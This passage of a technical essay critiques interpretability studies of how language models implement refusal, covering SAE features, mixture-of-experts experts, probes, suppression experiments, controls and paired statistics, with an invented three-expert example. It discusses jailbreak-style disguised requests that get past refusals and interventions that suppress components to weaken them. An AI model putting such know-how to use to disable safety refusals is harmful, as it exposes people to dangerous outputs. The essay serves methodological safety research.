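A single direction for harm may combine many concepts. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the individual SAE features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, small open-weight models from Google and Meta. They began with features closely aligned with the refusal direction, then estimated how much each contributed to the word "I" at the start of the reply, as in "I cannot help with that".

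Yeo and colleagues did this separately for seven categories of harmful question, which gave a list of 20 features for each. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. They call these *common* and the rest *specific*, although a "specific" feature could be on as many as six lists.

Suppressing the common features led both models to give harmful answers much more often than suppressing the specific ones, even when the specific features came from the same category as the questions. In Llama, suppressing the specific features did very little. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the common features are closely tied to refusal and that the specific ones represent harmful concepts such as violence or drugs.

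Part of the gap may come from the design, because the researchers held one group of features at its original activity while they suppressed the other. If a feature for drugs leads to refusal by activating the common features, holding the common features fixed blocks that effect, and suppressing the drug feature will seem to do little. The result is therefore consistent with harm features activating refusal features, but it doesn't measure how much the harm features matter overall.

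A further experiment let the refusal features respond. Yeo and colleagues suppressed the specific features and measured how far the activity of the common features, *A*, fell at the end of the prompt:

$$\frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

| Model | Features suppressed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
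| Gemma | Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In both models, about half of the refusal features' activity depended on the harm features. The comparison with random features is less demanding than it looks, because the intervention rescales a feature's activity, which has no effect on inactive features, and most SAE features are inactive on any given token. The random set was 100 times larger than the set of harm features, which partly makes up for this. A better control would use features that are about as active on the same prompts but represent something unrelated to harm.

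The harm features may be close to topic detectors. Yeo and colleagues observe that they tend to be active on particular words in the request, and Zhao and colleagues say they often correspond to dangerous trigger words. A feature for drugs might be just as active when a patient asks about a prescription. If so, it would be a topic detector that feeds into refusal, like the shortcut in the first section, where a subject alone comes to trigger refusals. The way the researchers selected features doesn't rule this out, because their refusal direction came from separate sets of harmful and harmless instructions. Their example pairs instructions for a bomb with instructions for a cake, which differ in topic as well as harm. Recording the same features on harmful and harmless questions about drugs would show whether they respond to the harm or only to the topic.

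A feature on all seven lists can't be a detector for just one of the seven subjects. Chance is also an implausible explanation. If there were only 200 candidates, a randomly chosen feature would have a 1 in 10 chance of making any one list, and a 1 in 10 million chance of making all seven. But a feature could make every list without having a general role in refusal. The candidates all lay close to the same refusal direction, and the researchers scored them all by their effect on the same word, so a feature for first-person sentences might make every list. The questions may also have a common form. The suppression results are better evidence that the shared features control refusal, though they apply to the features as a group, not to each one.

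Yeo and colleagues also looked at harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one plainly and kept those where the model refused the plain version. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% less active than on the plain version in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When the model refused the disguised request anyway, they were only 18% and 10% less active. In both models, the activity of these features therefore tracks whether the model refuses.

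When the disguise worked, the harm features were only 10% less active in Llama, much as we'd expect of harm detectors, but 49% less active in Gemma. Perhaps the disguise kept Gemma from recognising the harm, or perhaps it just removed the words the features respond to.

### SAFEX's detection and control experts

*SAFEX* applies similar reasoning to experts. Its researchers assumed that an expert that detects harm should stay active when somebody disguises a harmful request, while an expert that controls the response should drop out when the disguise works. From repeated samples they compiled a list of the most active experts for plain harmful requests, $E_{\text{plain}}$, and another for disguised ones, $E_{\text{disguised}}$. They then defined two groups:

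$$E_{\text{detection}} = E_{\text{plain}} \cap E_{\text{disguised}}, \qquad E_{\text{control}} = E_{\text{plain}} \setminus E_{\text{disguised}}$$

Detection experts appear on both lists, while control experts appear only on the list for plain requests. A revised abstract of *SAFEX* describes the detection group as specialising in "identifying and recognizing harmful content", but many other kinds of expert would fit the definitions.

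| What the expert responds to | On the plain list | On the disguised list | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, whatever the subject | Yes | Yes | Detection |
| Nearly all text | Yes | Yes | Detection |
| Finance, if it is common in the requests | Yes | Yes | Detection |
| Short, direct questions | Yes | No | Control |
| The wording of refusals | Yes | No, if the disguises work | Control |

Neither formula removes experts that are also often active on harmless prompts. There could be many of these, since harmless and plain harmful requests produced similar patterns of activity. Subtracting the list for harmless prompts from both groups would remove experts that respond to nearly all text, but not the finance expert, unless the harmless prompts also contained a lot of text about finance.

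The control group has another problem, because disguising a request changes its wording, length and layout as well as the response. An expert for short questions might drop off the list because the disguised requests are longer. The lists also cover the model's reply, so an expert for apologies could end up in this group too.

Many of the disguises also failed, as Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 93.6% of the plain requests and still refused 45.2% of the disguised ones. Suppose an expert has a rate of 0.30 on requests that the model refuses and 0.05 on those that it answers. It would average about 0.28 on the plain requests and 0.16 on the disguised ones. If the cutoff for both lists were 0.15, this expert would be on both and would count as a detection expert under the formula, even though its activity depends only on whether the model refuses.

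A more informative test would compare disguised requests that the model refused with disguised requests that it answered, using the same type of disguise in both groups. If an expert is more active on the refused requests, the disguise can't explain the difference. Applying the disguises to harmless requests as well would show which experts respond to the disguise.

### What SAFEX's probe can establish

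The researchers checked the detection experts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a label from a component's output. For each expert, they averaged its output over the tokens of the prompt, giving a vector *h*, and trained the probe to predict whether the prompt was harmful:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(W h + b)$$

Here *W* and *b* are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. For comparison, probes were trained the same way on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions.

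In Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen3, the probes on detection experts did better on held-out prompts than those on random experts, by every measure the researchers used. They published the scores only as box plots. The accuracy axis is marked from 0.7 to 0.9, so the random experts' probes seem to have predicted harm fairly well too. This isn't surprising, because an expert computes its output from the hidden state, and if the hidden state carries information about harm, the output of almost any expert will carry some of it. A successful probe shows that an expert's output contains this information, but not that the expert specialises in harm or that the rest of the model uses the information.

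The detection experts' advantage could also come from how they were selected. The researchers chose experts that were activated often, so these experts process more of each prompt than a typical neighbouring expert does. If each average covered only the tokens that reached the expert, the detection experts' averages would reflect more of the prompt and contain less noise. Experts that are activated equally often on harmless prompts would make a fairer baseline.

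A probe can also do well by recognising subjects. Suppose half the test prompts are harmful, and that a fraction *q* of the harmful prompts and *r* of the harmless ones are about fraud, weapons or drugs. A probe that calls a prompt harmful whenever it is about one of those subjects has an accuracy of

$$\frac{q + (1 - r)}{2}$$

If *q* is 0.85 and *r* is 0.05, the probe's accuracy is 0.90, even though it can't distinguish a fraudster's prompt from a bank clerk's. *SAFEX* takes its labelled prompts from public benchmarks and doesn't describe matching them by subject.

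### How harm probes fail on new data

A held-out test set usually comes from the same sources as the training set, so the same trigger words and phrasing will identify harmful prompts in both. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* computed directions for several kinds of harm at different stages of a model's training and tested how well each direction separated harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones. The scores were very high even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, so the researchers suspected that the probes were exploiting the test setup.

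An easy control is to run the same probe on a barely trained model. If it scores as well there as on the finished model, passing the test doesn't require a learned concept of harm. Another useful check is to train a classifier on word counts alone, because it can't use the meaning of a sentence.

Probes can also miss harm in long inputs. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that standard linear probes, which average over all the tokens of a prompt, missed 99% of attacks in long inputs after training on short ones. Twenty harmful tokens in a text of 10,000 make up only 0.2% of the average. A probe that averaged within short windows and took the highest value missed only 3%, also after training only on short inputs. The same dilution would affect *SAFEX*'s probe and any routing share averaged over a whole prompt. An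 expert could therefore respond strongly to a fraudulent sentence in a long bank statement and still appear inactive.

Detectors built on a model's internal states don't always fail on new data. Researchers at Anthropic tested ways to detect harmful content with less computation, including linear probes, and found that large savings might be possible with minimal loss of performance on held-out prompts, including some that external testers had written to attack other classifiers. The researchers caution against taking the results at face value until somebody has tried to defeat these particular detectors. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, a detector that reads a model's internal states, and reports that it generalises better to unseen benchmarks than guard models that generate a verdict as text. But a new benchmark may contain much the same subjects and alarming words as the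 old ones, so good performance on it is weaker evidence that a detector recognises harm than good performance on matched pairs.

A probe's score also depends on which answers count as correct. Yeo and colleagues trained one probe on a model's full activations and another on the refusal features alone, using plain harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both on new plain harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. For the disguised requests, they counted "harmless" as correct, because they wanted the probe to track whether the model refused.

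| Model | Probe | Accuracy on plain requests | Accuracy on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Full activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama | Full activations | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The score of 0.03 means that the probe on Llama's full activations labelled 97% of the disguised harmful requests as harmful, so it predicted refusal badly but may have detected harm very well. In Gemma, the probe labelled 48% as harmful. The probes on refusal features mostly gave the opposite answer and followed the model's response. This supports the distinction between harm and refusal, at least in Llama, where the full activations still carried a signal that the refusal features had largely lost. However, the test included no disguised *harmless* requests, so the probe on Llama's full activations might label almost anything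 in that style as harmful.

A stricter test of the expert in the fraud example would be to train a probe on the expert's output for matched pairs about medicine, weapons and computer security, then test the probe on matched pairs about finance. The finance pairs should include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. If the probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and did so better than probes on experts used equally often, neither financial vocabulary nor the model's refusals could explain the result.

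## Switching components off and measuring what changes

Even if the expert in the fraud example passed every test so far, its response to harm might not affect the model's replies. Later layers receive the expert's output mixed with the output of other experts and of attention, and the part that separates fraud from honest banking may have no effect on what they compute. Recording activity can't show whether it does. Researchers have to run the model twice on the same prompts, once normally and once with the expert switched off, and compare the replies. If the replies change by more than chance would explain, switching off the expert caused the change. Working out the expert's role from that change is harder.

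### What suppression does to a layer

When researchers stop a router from choosing an expert, the layer usually uses the expert with the next-highest score instead. In the earlier example with four experts, the fraud token had scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and went to experts 1 and 2. With expert 1 switched off, it goes to experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The reply could then change because expert 1's contribution is gone, because expert 2's weight has more than doubled, or because expert 3 runs when it normally wouldn't.

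SAE features have no substitutes of this kind. Researchers can subtract a feature's contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the hidden state and leave the rest unchanged. They can also set the feature to its average activity or to its activity on another prompt. These choices can give different results.

### The pattern each role predicts

The first section defines a refusal component as one that changes how often the model refuses across subjects. A component that the model needs for everything could also meet this definition, because switching it off may damage the model so badly that it stops refusing. To claim that a component serves refusal in particular, researchers also need to show that the model keeps its other abilities without it.

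| Component switched off | Refusals of harmful financial requests | Refusals of other harmful requests | Accuracy on financial questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal component | Fall | Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Topic detector (finance) | May change | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| Generally important component | May change | May change | Falls | Falls |

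Switching off a harm detector that the model relies on when deciding whether to refuse would produce the same pattern as switching off a refusal component, and the detector would be a refusal component as well. If the model ignores the detector, switching it off should change nothing in the table.

A single refusal rate for all subjects can't distinguish the first two rows. If a fraction $q_s$ of the harmful requests are about subject *s*, and the refusal rate on that subject is $R_s$, the overall fall is

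$$\sum_s q_s \left(R_s^{\text{before}} - R_s^{\text{after}}\right)$$

Suppose a quarter of the requests are about finance and the model refuses 92% of requests on every subject. If switching off a finance expert ended all refusals of financial requests and affected no others, the overall refusal rate would fall by 23 points. That would look like strong evidence for a refusal component, even though the refusal rate for the other three-quarters of requests had not changed.

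### Controls and what each one rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Switch off randomly chosen experts | Losing any experts would have the same effect |
| Match the number of experts | The candidate set was simply larger |
| Match the share of routing (the traffic) | The candidate set handled more of the text |
| Match the number in each layer | Any experts at that depth would do |
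| Check for broken output | Garbled replies passed for compliance, or for refusals |
| Test general ability | The model lost knowledge or skills that it needs for any task |
| Include harmless prompts | The model now refuses, or accepts, nearly everything |

To measure the effect against controls, researchers can switch off the candidate set *T* and then *m* control sets, $C_1$ to $C_m$, and compare the refusal rates:

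$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(C_i) \;-\; R(T)$$

Researchers also need to know how much the control sets differ from one another. If *T* lowers refusals more than all *m* control sets do, the probability of this by chance is 1/(*m* + 1). With ten random sets this probability is about 9%, and researchers need at least 19 sets to reach the usual 5%. Each control set should ideally match the candidate in number, traffic and layers, because a set that matches in only one respect does not rule out the other explanations.

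Checking for broken output matters because garbled text can raise or lower the refusal count. If replies are classified by searching for stock refusal phrases, a string of repeated words counts as compliance. In the Mixtral study, Siddiky counted any reply that didn't meaningfully help with the harmful request as "restricted", which grouped nonsense with refusals. Counting broken replies separately avoids both errors.

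### Twelve experts out of 6,144

The best-known suppression result comes from *SAFEX*, which switched off the experts in its control group. These were the experts that were consistently among the most active on plain harmful requests but not on disguised ones.

| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
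| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The abstract says that the refusal rate in Qwen3 dropped by 22%. The table shows a drop of 22 percentage points, which is 23.5% of the original rate. The model still refused more than 70% of harmful requests, so most of its refusals didn't depend on these 12 experts.

The paper compares each modified model with the original version, and reports no result for randomly chosen experts. The closest thing to a control is a second set of 15 experts in Qwen3, chosen without repeated sampling. Switching those off lowered refusals by only 7 points. Evidently not every set of very active experts has the full effect, but one alternative set isn't enough to tell how unusual a 22-point drop is. Random experts would be a weak control anyway, because the 12 experts were among the most active in the model and 12 random ones would probably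 handle much less text.

The researchers tested the detection group with probes and the control group with suppression. Switching off each group separately would have been more informative. Under their account, a model without its detection experts should have trouble recognising harm, while a model without its control experts should still recognise harm but refuse less. The researchers also report only one refusal rate per model, with no breakdown by subject, so the drop in refusals could be concentrated in a few subjects.

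### Making replies safer

Fayyaz and colleagues tried to make replies safer by having the router favour the experts that had been more active on refusals than on unsafe answers, and avoid those with the opposite pattern. The share of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe rose by up to 20 percentage points.

That maximum comes from Qwen3 on one benchmark of 60 harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak, where the share of safe replies rose from 7% to 27%, or about 12 more replies. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen3 already gave safe replies to at least 98% of the prompts, so it had little room to improve. Mixtral started lower and gained between 3 and 14 points across the four benchmarks.

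Making a model refuse everything would also raise its safety score. Fayyaz and colleagues checked for this with 100 harmless instructions containing misleading verbs, such as a question about how to "capture precious moments". Every model complied with all of them, with or without the change. This is some evidence that the favoured experts do more than produce apologetic wording, since a model that only apologised more should have apologised to some harmless prompts too. But the unchanged models refused none of these prompts either, so the set may be too easy to reveal a small rise in refusals. XSTest, which older models often failed, would be a harder test.

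Another language model rated the fluency of replies to harmless prompts, and the ratings barely changed. However, a fluent reply can be wrong, and a classifier for unsafe content doesn't measure whether a reply addresses the question. The experiment also favoured one group of experts while suppressing the other, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the gain.

### Choosing experts by sensitivity

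Siddiky and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison of suppressed experts so far, to test whether refusal depends on the experts used more on harmful prompts. In each of five models, they ranked the experts by the difference score and by a second measure, *router-gradient sensitivity*. This is how strongly the model's error in predicting a prompt's words responds to small changes in the router's weights for that expert. As with frequency, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

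They switched off five sets of increasing size in each model and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. With equal numbers of experts, switching off the sets chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more than switching off the sets chosen by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random sets in all 25. The exception was the smallest set in Qwen3, where switching off the frequency-chosen experts removed four refusals and switching off the sensitivity-chosen experts removed one. The tally was the same when the sets were matched by traffic instead of by number of experts.

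The sensitive experts also tended to be deeper in the model, so the researchers added a control that used the most frequently chosen experts, with the same number in each layer as the sensitive set. Selecting experts by sensitivity did better in 23 comparisons and tied in two. The table gives the number of refusals out of 100 for the largest sets.

| Model | No suppression | Chosen by sensitivity | Chosen by frequency, same layers |
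|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| OLMoE | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

Switching off the frequency-chosen experts in OLMoE made the model refuse more. Switching off random sets of experts also raised refusals, at every set size, so the increase is not good evidence that the frequency-chosen experts normally hold refusals down. The model may just refuse more when its routing is disturbed. The fall from 34 to 9 is harder to dismiss because random suppression raised refusals.

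The 25 comparisons are far from independent, because the larger sets within each model contain the smaller ones and the same 100 test prompts are used throughout. Counting five results, one per model, would be safer. Sensitivity did better overall in all five, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

It remains unclear why sensitivity works. The score measures how well the model predicts the *prompt* and doesn't involve refusals. As Siddiky and colleagues say, it isn't a direct "safety gradient". Perhaps the experts that help a model predict the rest of a harmful request also represent the request's purpose, which later layers use to refuse. The score might also pick out experts that strongly influence everything the model does, like the driver experts discussed earlier. Subtracting the score on harmless prompts should remove some of these, but the two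 prompt sets came from different collections, so the remainder could reflect differences in subject or style. Repeating the ranking on matched pairs would help. So would basing the score on the probability of a refusal, which should produce a better ranking if these experts' role is to bring about refusals.

The models gave no broken replies in these experiments, and they refused none of the 100 harmless prompts after the sensitive experts were switched off. The researchers note that these results don't show that the models kept their accuracy or general ability.

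### Experts that harmless prompts prefer

In an earlier study of Mixtral, Siddiky instead switched off the five experts that leaned most towards harmless prompts. Restricted replies fell from 24 to 14 when the experts were chosen by frequency, as noted in the first section, and from 34 to 22 when they were chosen by sensitivity.

Those totals don't show that replies changed in both directions. With the frequency-chosen experts off, 18 replies went from restricted to unrestricted and 8 went the other way. If switching experts off had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With the sensitivity-chosen experts off, the split was 15 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. So the second result is unlikely to be random variation between replies, while the first could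 be.

Without a random control, though, neither result can be attributed to these particular experts. Losing any five might have done the same.

### Safety components or generally important ones

Zhang and colleagues re-tested the interventions from *SAFEX* and SteerMoE on five models, using them to weaken refusals. They measured general ability with 513 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 45.4% with the *SAFEX* intervention and to 59.0% with SteerMoE's.

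| Model | Unmodified | *SAFEX* intervention | SteerMoE intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.3% | 56.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 | 78.4% | 53.6% | 68.4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77.2% | 52.0% | 65.7% |
| OLMoE | 55.2% | 33.7% | 44.6% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Measured from there, the models lost over half of their accuracy under the *SAFEX* intervention and about a quarter under SteerMoE's. A refusal component should have left these scores alone. Zhang and colleagues were comparing the interventions with a method of their own, so an independent repetition would be valuable, but losses of 20 points or more in every model are too large to put down to the choice of questions. (The figures for SteerMoE don't tell us what its protective version does to accuracy.)

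Removing even a very small number of experts can cause a loss of this size. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) identified a handful of experts whose outputs contain extremely large values. These values help create *attention sinks*, tokens that a model's attention steps weight heavily whatever the text is about. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts, and switching off three of this kind cut its accuracy on MMLU from 77.8% to 56.0% and on school maths problems from 89.6% to 42.4%. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, switching off ten such experts reduced the average score on five reasoning benchmarks from 75.6% to 1.8%.

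Removing the same number of random experts left MMLU accuracy in Qwen3 at 77.8%, and so did removing random experts from the same layers. Su and colleagues had found a very large effect that passed both controls, in experts with no known connection to safety. If someone had measured only refusals, these experts might have looked central to the model's safety mechanism. Researchers need to test other abilities to show that a set of experts affects refusal specifically, because random controls show only that the set is unusual.

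The 12 experts in *SAFEX* may include some of these three. *SAFEX* selected experts by how often they were active, while Su and colleagues selected them by the size of their outputs. Comparing the two lists for Qwen3 would show whether they overlap. The losses on MMLU are similar (about 25 points and 22 points), although the two groups used different versions of the model and different numbers of questions.

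For now, the *SAFEX* experts are better described as "generally important" than as "safety-critical", because the evidence that they are needed for answering exam questions is at least as strong as the evidence that they are needed for refusing. They could still contribute to refusal, since one expert can have several roles.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by looking for a second set of experts that, when switched off, reduces accuracy just as much but doesn't change refusals. If they found one, general damage couldn't explain why refusals fell with the first set. Su and colleagues' experts would be good candidates, but their paper doesn't report refusals. Finding a set that lowered refusals when switched off but left accuracy intact would be even stronger evidence.

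A test for topic detectors needs to measure accuracy separately for each subject. Zhang and colleagues asked only nine questions on each subject in MMLU, so a single answer changes a subject's accuracy by 11 percentage points, and a loss confined to finance would be hard to detect. Testing the expert in the fraud example would take several hundred financial questions and about as many on other subjects.

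### Why no effect does not prove no role

The expert in the fraud example may contribute to refusals even if switching it off leaves them unchanged, because other parts of the model can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in the recall of facts, where removing one attention layer led another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in individual attention heads, the smaller units within those layers, across a million tokens of ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still changed the output slightly.

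Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components don't need to detect any damage. Some components oppose others all the time, and their opposition fades when the signal they oppose disappears. In four chat models, the researchers studied how the model judges a statement true or false. They varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most to the verdict, on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. Between those limits, the contribution of a later component *r* followed a straight line:

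$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*, which pushes back in proportion to the signal's strength. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero. In this invented example, an expert adds 4 to the score, a counterweight that partly offsets the expert subtracts 2.5, and everything else adds 1, for a total of 2.5. Switching off the expert removes its 4 points, but it also removes the counterweight's −2.5, because there is no longer anything to offset. The score falls to 1, so the model still refuses. A suppression test that counts refusals would show no change, even though the expert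 contributed more to the score than anything else did.

Ahmad and colleagues tested models without routed experts, on a task unrelated to refusal, so nobody yet knows how common counterweights to refusal are. An MoE layer can also compensate for a missing expert because the expert that replaces it may do nearly the same job. Suppressing experts may also leave some of what produces a refusal intact, since Marbut and colleagues concluded that part of the refusal signal bypasses the experts.

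The scale also helps explain why two ways of suppressing the same component can disagree. Setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. If its activity is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, the neutral point is 4, and setting it to zero pushes it past its value for false statements. Setting it to its average over some collection of text could put it above, below or at the neutral point, depending on the text.

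When switching off an expert has no effect, researchers can say only that the model refuses as often without it. To learn more, they can measure the probability that the reply begins with a refusal, which would reveal a drop too small to change the reply itself. They can switch off groups of experts that might substitute for each other, along with control groups of the same size. They can also strengthen the expert and see whether refusals rise, provided that the model doesn't already refuse almost everything. If none of this affects refusals, the expert probably matters little to them on the prompts tested.

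## A worked case: three experts and a set of financial requests

The tests described so far can rank the same experts very differently. The case below shows this with three experts, A, B and C, from an imaginary MoE model. **All the numbers about these experts are invented**, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The model has 32 layers of 16 experts each, or 512 in all, and uses two experts per layer for each token. The average routing share is therefore 6.25%, and no expert's share can exceed 50%.

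The table gives each expert's average share, in percent, on four kinds of prompt. "Ordinary" prompts are harmless ones.

| Expert | Harmful finance | Ordinary finance | Harmful other | Ordinary other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

### The first ranking

Suppose the researchers haven't yet separated the four kinds of prompt. They have one harmful set, of which 60% happens to be about finance, and one harmless set, of which 10% is. Expert A's difference score is

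$$(0.6 \times 18 + 0.4 \times 4) - (0.1 \times 16 + 0.9 \times 3) = 12.4 - 4.3 = 8.1$$

percentage points. The same calculation gives 6.5 for B and 1.0 for C, so A looks like the safety expert.

The harmful set in this example exaggerates the share of financial requests, but real sets also contain a disproportionate number of them. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier refusal datasets into 44 categories. Fraud was among the most over-represented, with about three times as many prompts as self-harm. The paper's own benchmark has ten harmful instructions in every category.

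If four of those 44 categories were about money, 9% of the harmful prompts would be financial. With the same harmless set as before, A's score would drop to 1.0 and B's would be 6.0, which ranks them correctly. But the ranking is correct only because the harmless set is also about 10% finance. If half the harmless set were finance, A would score −4.2 and look like an expert for harmless text.

### Separating subject from harm

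With the four kinds of prompt kept apart, the researchers can compute the effects defined earlier for the two-by-two design.

| Expert | Difference score | Subject effect | Harm effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 6.5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A responds to finance and B responds to harm. The share of financial requests was 50 percentage points higher in the harmful set than in the harmless one. That imbalance alone adds 0.5 × 13.5, or 6.75 points, to A's score, which is most of it, but only half a point to B's.

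A's harm effect of 1.5 points may still be real. Suppose shares vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 6 points, there are 100 prompts of each kind, and the harmful and harmless prompts form matched pairs with a correlation of 0.75. The standard error of a harm effect is then 0.3 points, so A's effect is five standard errors from zero and C's is more than three. Neither expert is a harm detector, though. A is four times as active on ordinary finance as on harmful requests about other subjects, and C's share hardly changes from one kind of prompt to another. With enough prompts, almost any expert will show a statistically significant harm effect, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

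B needs one more check. The model refuses most harmful requests, so B might be responding to refusal rather than harm. If B's share stays near 8% on harmful requests that the model answers, and near 2% on harmless ones that the model refuses, then B is a harm detector.

### Which changes exceed the noise

Next, the researchers switch off each of the 512 experts in turn. Each time, they test the model on 100 new harmful prompts, half of them about finance, and on 500 finance exam questions. The unmodified model refuses 90 of the prompts and answers 70% of the questions correctly. Refusals fall to 86 without A, 88 without B and 65 without C. Accuracy falls to 58% without A but stays at 70% without B or C.

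To see which of these changes could be chance, they can start with the standard error of a difference between two proportions. If the model refuses a fraction $p_1$ of *n* prompts before the change and $p_2$ after it, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For expert A's refusals, the standard error of the change is √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The fall of 4 points is smaller than that, so chance could easily explain it. As a rough rule, chance is an unlikely explanation only when a change exceeds two standard errors.

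This formula treats the two runs as if they had used different prompts, when in fact they used the same ones. Many prompts are so plainly harmful that the model refuses them with or without the expert. The formula counts the variation between these prompts and the milder ones as noise, although it affects both runs equally. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each prompt first and computing the standard error from those differences. If *b* replies change from refusal to answer and *c* change from answer to refusal, the paired standard error is

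$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The totals don't show how many replies changed, because a fall of four could come from four changed replies or from forty. The table adds invented counts, where "lost" means a refusal or a correct answer disappeared and "gained" means one appeared.

| Measure | Change in points | Unpaired standard error | Lost | Gained | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
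| Refusals without A | −4 | 4.6 | 7 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Refusals without B | −2 | 4.4 | 5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Refusals without C | −25 | 5.6 | 28 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Finance accuracy without A | −12 | 3.0 | 80 | 20 | 1.9 |

By either method, only the last two changes exceed the noise. McNemar's test, which compares the split among the outcomes that changed with what coin tosses would produce, leads to the same conclusion. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the 7 to 3 for expert A's refusals about 1 time in 3, and one at least as uneven as expert C's 28 to 3 about 1 time in 200,000.

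A paired comparison can change whether a result reaches the usual significance threshold. In Siddiky's test of the Mixtral experts chosen by sensitivity, restricted replies fell from 34 to 22. Without pairing, that fall is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the threshold. But 15 replies stopped being restricted and 3 became restricted, so the paired standard error is 4.1 points and the fall is 2.9 standard errors, above the threshold.

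The version of McNemar's test matters in closer cases. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe the exact version as too conservative and favour a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For Siddiky's other experiment, with a split of 18 to 8, the exact test gives 7.6% and the mid-*p* test 5.2%. If a result depends on which version is used, the experiment needs more prompts.

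Standard errors are also less reliable for small prompt sets. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that 95% intervals built from standard errors contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 90 refusals out of 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 83% to 94%, while the usual formula gives 84% to 96%.

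The wording of prompts and the judge that classifies replies may add further error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. At 60%, the true standard errors would be two and a half times those reported. The fall in refusals without C would still be 2.0 standard errors, and the fall in accuracy without A would be 2.5.

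### What the small changes leave open

A's fall of four refusals and B's fall of two could be chance or small real effects. Averaging several replies per prompt would help to tell which. A model that samples its words can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so some of the changed replies will be due to sampling alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging helps a great deal. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest difference significant at the 5% level is 11 points without pairing or averaging, and 2 to 4 points with both.

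Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable word, because this changes the behaviour under study. A model that would otherwise refuse a request 55% of the time then refuses it every time, and a small push from one expert can make it never refuse.

Showing that B has *no* effect on refusals requires a different test. Suppose the researchers decided in advance that a fall of less than 5 points wouldn't matter. The measured fall for B is 2 points, but its 90% interval, the usual one for this purpose, extends to a fall of 6.6 points, so they can't rule out an effect that matters. If replies kept changing at the same rate, about 240 prompts would bring that end of the interval below 5 points.

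### Why C is the refusal component

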